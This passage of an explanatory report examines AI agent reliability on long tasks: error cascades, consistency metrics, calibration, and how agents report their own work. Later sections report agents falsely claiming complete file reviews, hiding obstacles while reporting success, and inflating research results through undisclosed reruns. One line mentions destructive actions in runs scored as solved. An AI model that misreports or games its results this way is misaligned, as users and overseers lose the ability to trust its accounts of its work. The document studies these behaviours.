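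Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks. When Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and required 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. Without reasoning, even the largest models tested could add up no more than six. The models all date from 2025, so these figures are better evidence of the effect of reasoning than of what current agents can do.

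The adding task leaves out much of what agents do. It has one correct method, the model receives no feedback from tools, and one wrong total counts as failure even if the model could later correct it. The paper also reports that earlier errors led to more errors in three more realistic agent benchmarks. Reasoning afresh would not stop every mistake from spreading. If an agent saves a wrong figure to a file and uses the file an hour later, the result will be wrong even if every later step is correct.

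*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a test that separately measures how well models recognise whether a record has appeared before, process the current record, and keep a count. In longer tasks, models made more errors in recognising duplicates, but they made no counting errors and processed individual records about as well as before. They were no worse at recognising a duplicate when the earlier record was the same distance back. Errors increased because longer tasks required models to remember records from further back, and because models more often mistook new records for old ones. The hazard may therefore rise in work that depends on much earlier details and stay flat in work that does not.

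Adding text to help the model also carried risks. Listing the codes it had already seen reduced duplicate errors but didn't eliminate them. With the rules repeated before every step, duplicate errors appeared within 25 steps in every trial. A block of irrelevant text before each step made the count fail every time. These results come from Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than leading agents, but they still give developers a reason to test reminders before adding them to a scaffold.

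### Consistency and robustness across 15 models

METR's repeated runs cover software tasks under fixed conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two other benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, and also varied the conditions. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench has agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

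Drawing on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar use of resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changes of data format and rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Three measures of how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
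| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

Each agent attempted every task five times. The outcome-consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each run would average 0.2.

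Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, gives average outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, these scores imply that two runs of the same task both passed or both failed 72% to 92% of the time. Agents were more consistent in the kinds of actions they chose (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they performed them (0.58 to 0.78). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

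These figures may overstate how consistent agents are. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the random sampling that normally varies its output, so the remaining differences came from sources such as rounding and server load. They acknowledge that agents may be less consistent under the settings that give the highest accuracy.

Robustness scores were higher, from 0.84 to 0.99. Each metric divides accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Rewording the request lowered accuracy the most, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. The reworded requests kept the meaning but added the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of ordinary users. Several models lost much more accuracy on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because a slight misreading can send a web search in an entirely different direction.

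Many agents scored close to 1 after tool faults, but the test was mild. The researchers triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would reach the agent as failures, so the high scores are weak evidence that agents can cope with a service that stays down.

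### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. On the Princeton tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Much of the difference between these ranges comes from how the researchers built the reliability score.

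An agent that always fails gets a high score for outcome consistency. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, higher than all but four others, while the lowest score, 0.55, is for an agent with 50.3% accuracy. An agent's consistency score can therefore fall as it improves from very poor to mediocre, because it no longer fails everything. Robustness has a similar weakness. It is a ratio to the agent's own normal accuracy, so it can be high when that accuracy is low, and the least accurate agent has a robustness score of 0.92.

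Two thirds of the consistency score comes from how similar an agent's actions and costs are between runs. This is useful to an auditor or someone setting a budget, but an agent that reaches the right answer by two different routes loses points. The paper accepts that variety can be desirable and suggests leaving out the action metrics in those cases.

Still, accuracy and reliability rise together on the tracker. The six most accurate agents have the six highest reliability scores, and the correlation across all 15 agents is about 0.9. Part of this correlation is built into the scoring, because agents that often fail while expressing high confidence score lower on predictability. The two scales have different starting points, so a smaller numerical rise in reliability does not by itself show that reliability has improved more slowly in practice.

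The tracker does support a narrower claim by Rabanser and colleagues, that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. Two agents in it have accuracies of 49.9% and 50.3%, but their outcome-consistency scores are 0.67 and 0.55. When each repeats a task, the first agent's runs agree about 79% of the time and the second's about 72%, a difference their accuracies don't show. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were also more accurate than their predecessors without being more reliable on the project's measures.

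The researchers corrected their measurements between the preprint and the final paper. The original formula scored every task with mixed results as zero, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. They also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file in their working directory or copies online, and closed both routes. According to Princeton, the general trend remained after they made these changes and added newer models.

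The full count of successes and failures on each task is the most useful result for someone supervising an agent, because an average consistency score doesn't distinguish tasks the agent reliably solves from tasks it reliably fails. That count covers only tasks that someone has already run several times and checked, so a user with a new task still has to judge whether it resembles the ones the agent always solves or the ones it never solves.

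## What step-by-step study of failed runs finds

Repeated runs show which tasks an agent fails, but someone has to read the trajectories step by step to find where a run went wrong and whether the agent had any way of knowing. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on 2,518 trajectories from software engineering, computer use and science.

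### How the researchers labelled the runs

In 1,851 of the runs, an agent uses a computer through a Linux terminal, taking 33 steps on average. Another 565 are attempts to fix real reported bugs in software projects, averaging 28 steps, and 102 are analyses of biological data, averaging 10.

A step counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions. The agent must have committed to a decision that changes the state of the task, so reading a file never counts. The decision must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, not in hindsight. It must also take the task off any path that could still solve it. Rahman and colleagues allow a later step to offset a mistake, and they count a run as recovered if it eventually solves the task, although the third condition, read literally, would rule out recovery. The first mistake is the earliest step that meets the definition.

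Two annotators looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step the first mistake occurred in. That is good agreement for work of this kind, but the labels for many individual runs are still open to dispute.

For software engineering and computer use, the researchers also checked and standardised step labels from existing collections. One collection comes from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), whose annotators started from the failing test and traced back to the earliest decision that led to it. People who start from a known failure can hardly avoid some hindsight, which the definition of a mistake is meant to exclude.

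Humans decided which steps were mistakes, and an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified the 6,967 mistakes using a list of 88 types grouped into ten families. Of the 88 types, 78 occurred. The judge also assessed whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one, and whether the agent ever noticed its first mistake. A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreed fairly well on the family (kappa 0.66) but poorly on the exact type (0.30), so the researchers draw conclusions only from the broader groupings. Both judges come from Google and may make the same errors.

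The percentages are better evidence of how runs go wrong than of how often today's agents fail, because all the software-engineering and computer-use runs come from five models released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was less than a tenth of the longest METR reported for public models in November 2026. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 appear only in the small science set.

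### What happens after the first mistake

The table sorts the runs by outcome and by whether annotators could identify a first mistake. The approximate figures follow from the published totals.

| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake identified | 343 | about 780 |
| No single first mistake | about 810 | 588 |

Of the runs with a first mistake, 69.5% never recovered. In 38.5% the agent never noticed the mistake, and in 72.6% it carried on regardless, either taking further actions or declaring the task done. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of all three the "failure signature", but it occurred in only 13.7% of the runs. The 38.5% figure implies that agents acknowledged the mistake in most runs, though usually only after an error message. They caught it when nothing was visibly broken in only about one run in seven.

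The researchers describe the findings on recovery and noticing as directional because they rest on smaller samples than the list of failure types. Their paper also still has gaps where some of these results should go. The recovery rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Computer use supplied about three quarters of the runs with a first mistake, and agents recovered much less often there. With an equal mix of computer use and software engineering, agents would never recover in about 55% of such runs.

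Agents are better at repairing small errors. For *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or between seven and eight per run. One error in each run was responsible for the failure. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 61.9%, while 31.4% persisted to the end. The remaining 6.6% stayed uncorrected but did no harm, as when an agent miscounted search results but no later decision relied on the count.

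The two studies are compatible, because Qi and colleagues count slips that would not meet the stricter definition of a mistake. Their results suggest that someone who interrupts a run at every error would mostly interrupt agents that were about to fix the problem. The decisive error often came in the middle of a run or later, and was not necessarily the first error.

In 43% of failed runs, annotators found no single first mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up gradually over several weak decisions. But their definition also covers runs in which every decision was reasonable given the evidence and the result was still wrong. The conversion script that silently drops records with an empty field could come from such a run.

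### Root faults and cascades

A root fault is a new error, and a cascade is an error that follows from an earlier one. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed and then issues five commands that the system rejects. The assumption is the root fault, and the rejected commands are cascades. Counting errors would make bad commands look like the main problem, although correcting the assumption would have prevented all five.

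The table shows how this affects the four largest families of mistakes. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Share of the family that are root faults | Share of all root faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action (invalid or repeated commands, wrong settings) | 45% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning (an approach that cannot work, drifting off task) | 24% | 46% | 24% |
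| Reasoning (false assumptions, wrong diagnoses) | 11% | 69% | 16% |
| Tools and environment (missing setup, wrong versions) | 7% | 75% | 11% |
| Six smaller families | 13% | 44% | 13% |

Most action faults cascade from earlier ones, but there are so many that action is still the largest source of root faults. Action is less prominent among first mistakes, accounting for 24% of them compared with 45% of all mistakes. Planning and reasoning together account for 46% of first mistakes and 35% of all mistakes. When a run has a clear first mistake, it is therefore most often a bad plan or a false belief, and bad commands tend to come later.

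Mistakes also tended to follow other mistakes. In software engineering, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The share of mistakes that were root faults, rather than inherited from earlier mistakes, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

This does not prove that one error causes the next. An agent may make several errors in a row because it has reached a hard part of the task, or annotators may mark the same bad idea at each step where it appears. The adding experiment by Sinha and colleagues is better evidence of cause because they planted the errors themselves. In that experiment, though, the effect disappeared in models that reasoned before answering.

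The clusters of wrong steps are also short. If the chance of a wrong step depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, a streak would last 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. The agent then goes back to sensible steps, possibly building on a result that is already wrong.

### Why software-engineering agents recover more often

After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software-engineering tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks. However, software-engineering agents overlooked their mistake more often, in 76% of cases, compared with roughly a quarter for computer-use agents, as inferred from the pooled figures. Science agents did badly at both noticing mistakes and solving tasks after them, but there were few science runs.

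Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback agents get. In software engineering, tests expose bad changes and confirm repairs. A terminal task may produce an error message that signals a problem without showing what a correct result would be, so the agent notices the problem but fails to fix it.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for instance by removing the tests. If failing tests helped agents recover, we would expect agents to mention the failures in their reasoning, and those that did to recover more often. But noticing an error made almost no difference to recovery within either domain. The recovery rate in software engineering was 76% whether or not agents noticed, and in computer use it was 18% when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Some of the reasoning may be missing, however, because OpenHands, one of the software-engineering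 scaffolds, does not record it.

The software-engineering mistakes may also have been less serious. The published shares imply that agents solved a little under 80% of the tasks on which annotators found no mistake, compared with 72% of those on which they found one. In computer use, the corresponding figures are about 50% and 19%. A first mistake therefore predicts failure much more strongly in computer use than in software engineering. In solved runs, Li and colleagues had marked steps that were redundant or that the agent later reversed. If the later study counted some of these steps as mistakes, part of the recovery rate reflects ordinary trial and error.

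The researchers conclude that the task and its feedback matter more than the scaffold, because the same pattern appeared under all four scaffolds. But only mini-SWE-agent ran in both domains, so the data can't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the task's.

### How a failed run ends quietly

In 84.1% of failed software-engineering and computer-use runs, annotators had labelled the last step correct. Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent. A short run in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a run can end this way, but it is not a data point because the researchers partly constructed their examples.

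An agent adds up the whole numbers in a file with a correct command, then prints the file to see its contents. In the third step it runs a command that counts the files in a system folder, which has nothing to do with the job. This is the first mistake and a root fault, since nothing the agent had seen called for it. The command is valid and returns 54, so no error message appears. In the fourth step the agent submits 54 as its answer. The user expected a number, so they have no reason to doubt it.

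This is a silent failure for the user, but it would not count towards the 84.1%, because the last step, submitting a wrong answer, is itself a mistake. Conversely, a run in which the agent stops and reports that it could not finish may end on a correct step and so count as silent. The figure shows that the last step is a poor place to look for the cause of a failure. It does not measure how many failed runs would fool a user, which depends on what the agent reports.

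The figure is also less exact than it looks. A caption in the same paper gives 83.5%, combining 70.7% for software engineering with 87.6% for computer use. Those two average to 83.5% only if about a quarter of the runs were software engineering. That matches software engineering's share of runs with a first mistake, but is about twice its share of failed runs. So the count may include runs in which the agent made a mistake but still solved the task, and leave out failures with no single mistake. Li and colleagues also removed 1,425 runs that timed out, which are among the easiest failures to recognise. Keeping them would probably have lowered the share of quiet endings.

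The labels can also miss harm in successful runs. A separate audit in the same study found destructive actions in runs scored as solved.

### Two other ways of classifying failures

Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks that a model could already do by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. In *ULTRAHORIZON*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead put agents in simulated worlds and asked them to work out the hidden rules. Their standard runs involve more than 60 tool calls on average, and those in the longest setting more than 400.

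| | Wang and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Websites, operating systems, databases, simulated robot arms | A grid with hidden scoring, letter sequences, an alien genetics laboratory |
| Models | GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B |
| Failure types | Environment, instruction, false assumption, planning, catastrophic forgetting, history error accumulation, memory limitation | Repetitive looping, premature convergence, incoherent planning, misaligned tool use, memory issues, uncontrolled experiments, error propagation, wrong model of the environment |
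| Underlying causes | Risks that arise during the run, and limits in the agent's design | Getting locked into early patterns, and gaps in basic ability |

Two of the terms are easily confused. Wang and colleagues use "catastrophic forgetting" for cases where the model stops following an instruction that is still in the text it can see. In "memory limitation", the information has dropped out of that text because it no longer fits.

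AI judges assigned the categories in both studies. Wang and colleagues checked their judge against two human experts on 40 failed runs. The experts agreed moderately with each other (kappa 0.61), and the judge agreed more closely with one of them (0.84). Their study has 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. According to the text, the runs came from the two models in the table, but some chart captions give the same counts for older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

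Planning errors were the largest category in all four of its domains, from 36.7% of failed operating-system runs to 94.9% of failed robot-arm runs. The robot-arm figure is weak evidence about agents in general, because the model had to write its whole plan before the arm moved and could not react. Still, the result fits the finding that first mistakes are most often bad plans or false beliefs, as does the work of Qi and colleagues, who traced about 60% of decisive errors to reasoning in both customer-service and coding tasks.

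The studies differ on how often errors build on earlier ones. Rahman and colleagues classify more than half of mistakes as cascades, whereas Wang and colleagues attribute 0.1% of failures in their operating-system runs to history error accumulation, and none in their other runs. This is probably because Rahman and colleagues classify every mistake in a run, while Wang and colleagues look for the cause closest to the point where the run broke down. If a bad plan leads to ten bad commands, the first method records ten cascades and the second records one planning error.

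The two studies' figures for memory failures are harder to reconcile. These failures account for 1.2% of mistakes in the step-by-step data, but in the other study they account for 18.3% of the GPT model's failed runs and 2.2% of the Claude model's. The gap between the two models on similar tasks suggests that memory failures depend heavily on the model, so a figure from one agent is a poor guide to another.

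### What changes as tasks get longer

Success falls steeply when researchers lengthen a task. On the robot-arm tasks, the GPT model succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length, then 41%, 26% and 7% as Wang and colleagues lengthened the tasks. If the second length had combined two independent tasks, each with a 93% chance of success, the model would have completed both about 86% of the time rather than 41%. Combining tasks therefore added difficulties, such as having to put down one block before picking up another.

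Whether the kinds of failure also change is less certain. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate in longer tasks, but their charts divide failures by domain and by model, not by length. Rahman and colleagues compare the early, middle and late parts of runs, not short and long tasks. Tool and environment faults fell from 14% of mistakes in the first third to about 3% in the last. Faults in finishing the task or checking the work appeared mainly late, at about 6% and 4%, and memory faults stayed rare.

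Luo and colleagues varied the task's length by hiding between one and five rules in the grid. GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4 with one rule to 5.6 with five, which they take as a sign that length itself is the main obstacle. But the score is the percentage of available rules that the agent found. On average, the agent found 0.34 rules when there was one to find, and 0.28 whether there were two, three, four or five. The longer task barely reduced the number of rules it found, but it didn't find more when more were available.

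One of their genetics runs shows how an agent can keep working without making progress. In this world, blue is dominant over white. When a cross produced both blue and white offspring, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that this suggested incomplete dominance or co-dominance, although ordinary dominance explains it equally well if the blue parent carries a hidden white gene. It then made five more blue-white crosses and recorded nearly the same conclusion after each, now describing it as confirmed. Every tool call succeeded, so nothing in the environment prompted it to reconsider.

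More time does little to help an agent in this position. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 13% of coding and terminal tasks within 10 rounds of action, 38% within 40 and 42% within 100, with no gain after that. In the hidden-rule worlds, GLM-4.5's scores peaked and then declined as Luo and colleagues allowed more steps. They had more success when they cleared the agent's history once it grew too long and told the agent to reread its notes. That helps when the history has become unmanageable, but in the genetics run the notes also contained the mistake.

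## What agents say about their own failed work

A user who relied on DeepSeek-V3's notes from the genetics run would not have learned of its mistake. Agents usually noticed their errors mid-run in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, but this helps the user only if the agent reports the error in its final message. Researchers have tested agents' accounts of their own work either by asking an agent how confident it is and comparing the answer with the result, or by comparing what the agent says it did with the record of the run.

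### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it succeeds on about 80% of the runs where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence for its successes than for its failures. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

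Suppose two agents each make 100 runs, of which 50 succeed, and rate the chance that each run succeeded. The first rates every run at 50%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user find the failures. The second rates its successes at 99% and its failures at 90%. It is badly overconfident, but a user who has noticed the pattern can accept only the runs rated above 95% and avoid every failure. With enough past results, a user can correct poor calibration by replacing the agent's ratings with observed success rates. This doesn't correct poor discrimination, because the ratings lack the information needed to tell successes from failures.

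Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, asking each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models, especially Claude models, were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, generally improved on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. It did not improve noticeably on GAIA's research questions, and it got worse there in some of the newest models.

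The project's combined predictability score can hide this difference. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The overconfident agent with perfect discrimination would score about 0.60, lower than the 0.75 for the agent that always answers 50%, even though its ratings are far more useful. Faulty benchmarks can also make agents look overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, measured calibration improved because agents no longer lost points for confidence in correct answers that the answer key marked wrong.

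### Predictions before, during and after a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems before trying it. It found that every model overestimated its success rate. The overestimate shrank in newer Claude models but showed no trend in GPT or Llama models. These were single-step problems, and the models answered without reasoning first, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

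In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 longer coding tasks that typically require changes to several files. A separate instance of the same model estimated the chance of success both during and after a run. During the run, it could see the trajectory so far. Afterwards, it saw the task, the project's code and the finished change, but could not run any tests.

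| When the model gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After seeing the finished change | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

The models' confidence fell about as much during runs that went on to succeed as during runs that failed, so the drop doesn't show that they were becoming more realistic. Stopping every run whose rating dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. The models then became confident again once they had finished the change. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was ten points too low three quarters of the way through and 34 points too high at the end.

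The models' estimates barely distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. Estimates made after the work was complete had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, perhaps because plausible code distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. With 100 tasks, though, the difference could be due to chance. Agreement between models didn't make the estimates reliable either. On 87% of tasks, all three models agreed beforehand on whether the attempt would succeed, but they were right on only 13% of those tasks.

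Across all three models, asking the reviewer to look for bugs cut the share of failed attempts given at least a 70% chance of success from 72% to 45%, at a little over twice the cost per review. One failed code change added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer judged the change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still drop the field before showing the result, and gave it 25%.

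For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, bug-hunting lowered the ratings of good and bad work equally. Kaddour and colleagues calibrated this model better by statistically correcting its original ratings than by having it hunt for bugs. Gemini and Claude lowered their ratings more for failures, which would mean they got better at telling good work from bad, but this too could be chance in a sample of this size.

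A user choosing among several attempts at one task needs an agent that can tell its good attempts from its bad ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured this ability separately, using two small Qwen models in a simulated household. The models' step-by-step confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 when comparing runs of different tasks, but about 0.65 when comparing runs of the same task. Counting the steps taken so far did better, at 0.68 to 0.75, presumably because runs in trouble tend to take longer. These models are far weaker than leading agents, but the results show that an agent can help a user decide which tasks to withhold from it and still be a poor judge of its own retries.

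### Claims of work the agent did not do

An agent's confidence rating can turn out wrong in good faith, but whether the agent opened a file is a matter of record. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used that record to test agents' reports without judging the quality of their work. They gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Every job was feasible, and all the files fitted within the amount of text each model can process at once. In their instructions, the researchers asked each agent to describe how it had scoped its review and put no pressure on it to mislead anyone.

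A file counted as opened if a single line found only in that file appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 reviews (68%). They explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted that the review was incomplete in 152. A language model sorted the reports into these categories after comparing them with the list of unopened files.

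The table gives results for five of the models. The last column is the residual failure rate for a user who accepts every report that doesn't mention a gap. The rate assumes that agents that opened every file reported no gaps.

| Model | Reviews with unopened files | Share of those that hid or denied the gap | Residual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 48% |
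| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 65% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 95% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| **All 12 models** | **68%** | **80%** | **63%** |

Relying on the agents' admissions would therefore have reduced the share of incomplete reviews only from 68% to 63%. An admission is worth acting on, but the lack of one is little evidence that a review is complete.

The models also misled in different ways. Fable 5 claimed a complete review in 39 of its 40 misleading reports, while Grok 4.6 simply didn't mention the gap in its review in 54 of its 62. A checker that looks for false statements would catch almost all of Fable 5's misleading reports but few of Grok 4.6's. The omissions are open to some dispute, since a targeted search can be a reasonable way to review a large project. But the agents had been asked how they scoped the work, and users can't judge whether a targeted search was adequate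 if they don't know the agent did one.

Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited delegating parts of the job to additional agents, called subagents. Requiring delegation led agents to cover more files, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete remained misleading.

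False reports also occur when an obstacle makes the task impossible. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments by Guo and colleagues (2026) in which agents faced broken tools, missing files and decoy sources, then concealed the obstacle and reported success. Developers also report on this behaviour in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic scores false completion claims in the cards for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

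The file-review test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so its rates may not apply to them. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of overreach, but that test does not measure whether a model reports its work accurately. A model can stay within its instructions and still give a false account of what it did.

### Overstated research and honest failure

Research tasks give an agent more room to mislead without stating anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method for training language models. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted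 for its slower training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The write-ups by Fable 5 and Sol made their results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If results vary randomly along a bell curve, the best of ten identical runs will on average score about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, even if the method does nothing. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

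Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods contributed little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on. GPT-6 Astra, tested later, had probably seen the human paper in training. It scored highest with a method based partly on that paper, and searched the project's code for the method's name, but did not mention it in the write-up. Overstating novelty may be a wider problem. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about biology research from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty".

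*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found much less misreporting. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission and rejected both attempts, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

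The agents had largely anticipated the experts' criticism. Over about 15 rounds of revision, a subagent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections. One agent ended its work with a report that rated its own paper a weak reject and listed what it would do with more time. The researchers read the agents' logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Subagents invented or misstated a result on five occasions, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught the problem each time. Without that instruction it might have missed some of these errors, since Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

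This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agents could tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The reviews were also too lenient. Most gave a weak reject to papers that the experts found clearly unacceptable. In their final reports, both agents cited favorable reviews of early drafts from the most lenient outside reviewing tool. One paper concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of a certain kind could work, which its expert reviewer called "a huge leap". A reader who trusted the reported experiments could still have accepted an unsupported conclusion.

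Two papers are too few to show how common either pattern is. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 114 of 135 AI-generated papers had integrity defects. Only three of the nine agents tested produced any paper that passed the integrity review. The clean logs in the two case studies therefore look more like a good result for one setup than the norm.

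### Why agents give false reports

An agent may give a false report because it doesn't know that it failed, because its training rewarded work that looked finished, or because it knows that it failed and misreports it. These explanations can overlap, since training can leave an agent confident in work it never checked or teach it to leave out problems it knows about.

The best explanation for the confidence results is that the models did not know the work had failed. In the coding experiment, the model giving the estimate had not done the work itself, so it had no failure of its own to hide, yet it rated most failed attempts highly. Favouritism doesn't explain the high ratings either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated changes written by its own model 23 points higher than changes written by another developer's model, but Gemini rated its own model's changes lower, and both were overconfident whichever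 model had written the changes.

Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the file reviews, because the agent could see the record of which files it had opened. Agents also admitted in about a fifth of the incomplete reviews that they had not read every file. But small Qwen models mistook new records for old ones in the record-counting test, and a similar error could lead an agent to believe it had read a file that it hadn't, even with the record available.

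Training could explain why agents overrate failed work more often than they underrate successful work. Kaddour and colleagues found that 62% of estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful ones were below 30%. If agents were merely unsure, the two kinds of error should be about equally common. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues (2026) suggesting that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, can make models more sensitive to what they think graders want, sometimes making them less honest. An agent whose grader sees only the final message gains nothing by admitting a problem that the grader would have missed. This explanation is plausible, but the file-review results don't test it, because they come from finished models rather than the same model at different stages of training.

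The best evidence that agents knowingly misreport comes from Epoch's transcripts, in which both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behaviour. Misreporting also doesn't appear to be a fixed trait of the models. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Epoch's task offered a numerical score to beat, which may have led the model to keep rerunning for a lucky result, but with so few runs the difference could have other causes.

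Further tests could separate these explanations. After an agent falsely claims to have reviewed every file, a researcher could ask it to list the files it opened. An accurate list would show that the agent had the information when it made the false claim. A list that included unopened files would suggest that the agent had lost track or was keeping up the false account. To help tell those two apart, the researcher could warn some agents that someone will compare their reports with the log. The warning would have to come after the work but before the report, since an earlier warning might lead agents to open more files. If the warned agents reported more honestly without reopening anything, losing track could not fully explain the false claims.

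A developer could test the role of training by running the same reviews on versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning. If false claims increased while the model's ability to list the files stayed the same, the training would be the likely cause. A plan to hide a gap in the agent's private reasoning is also strong evidence that the agent knew about the gap. Finding no such plan proves little, because a model need not write down everything that affects its answer.

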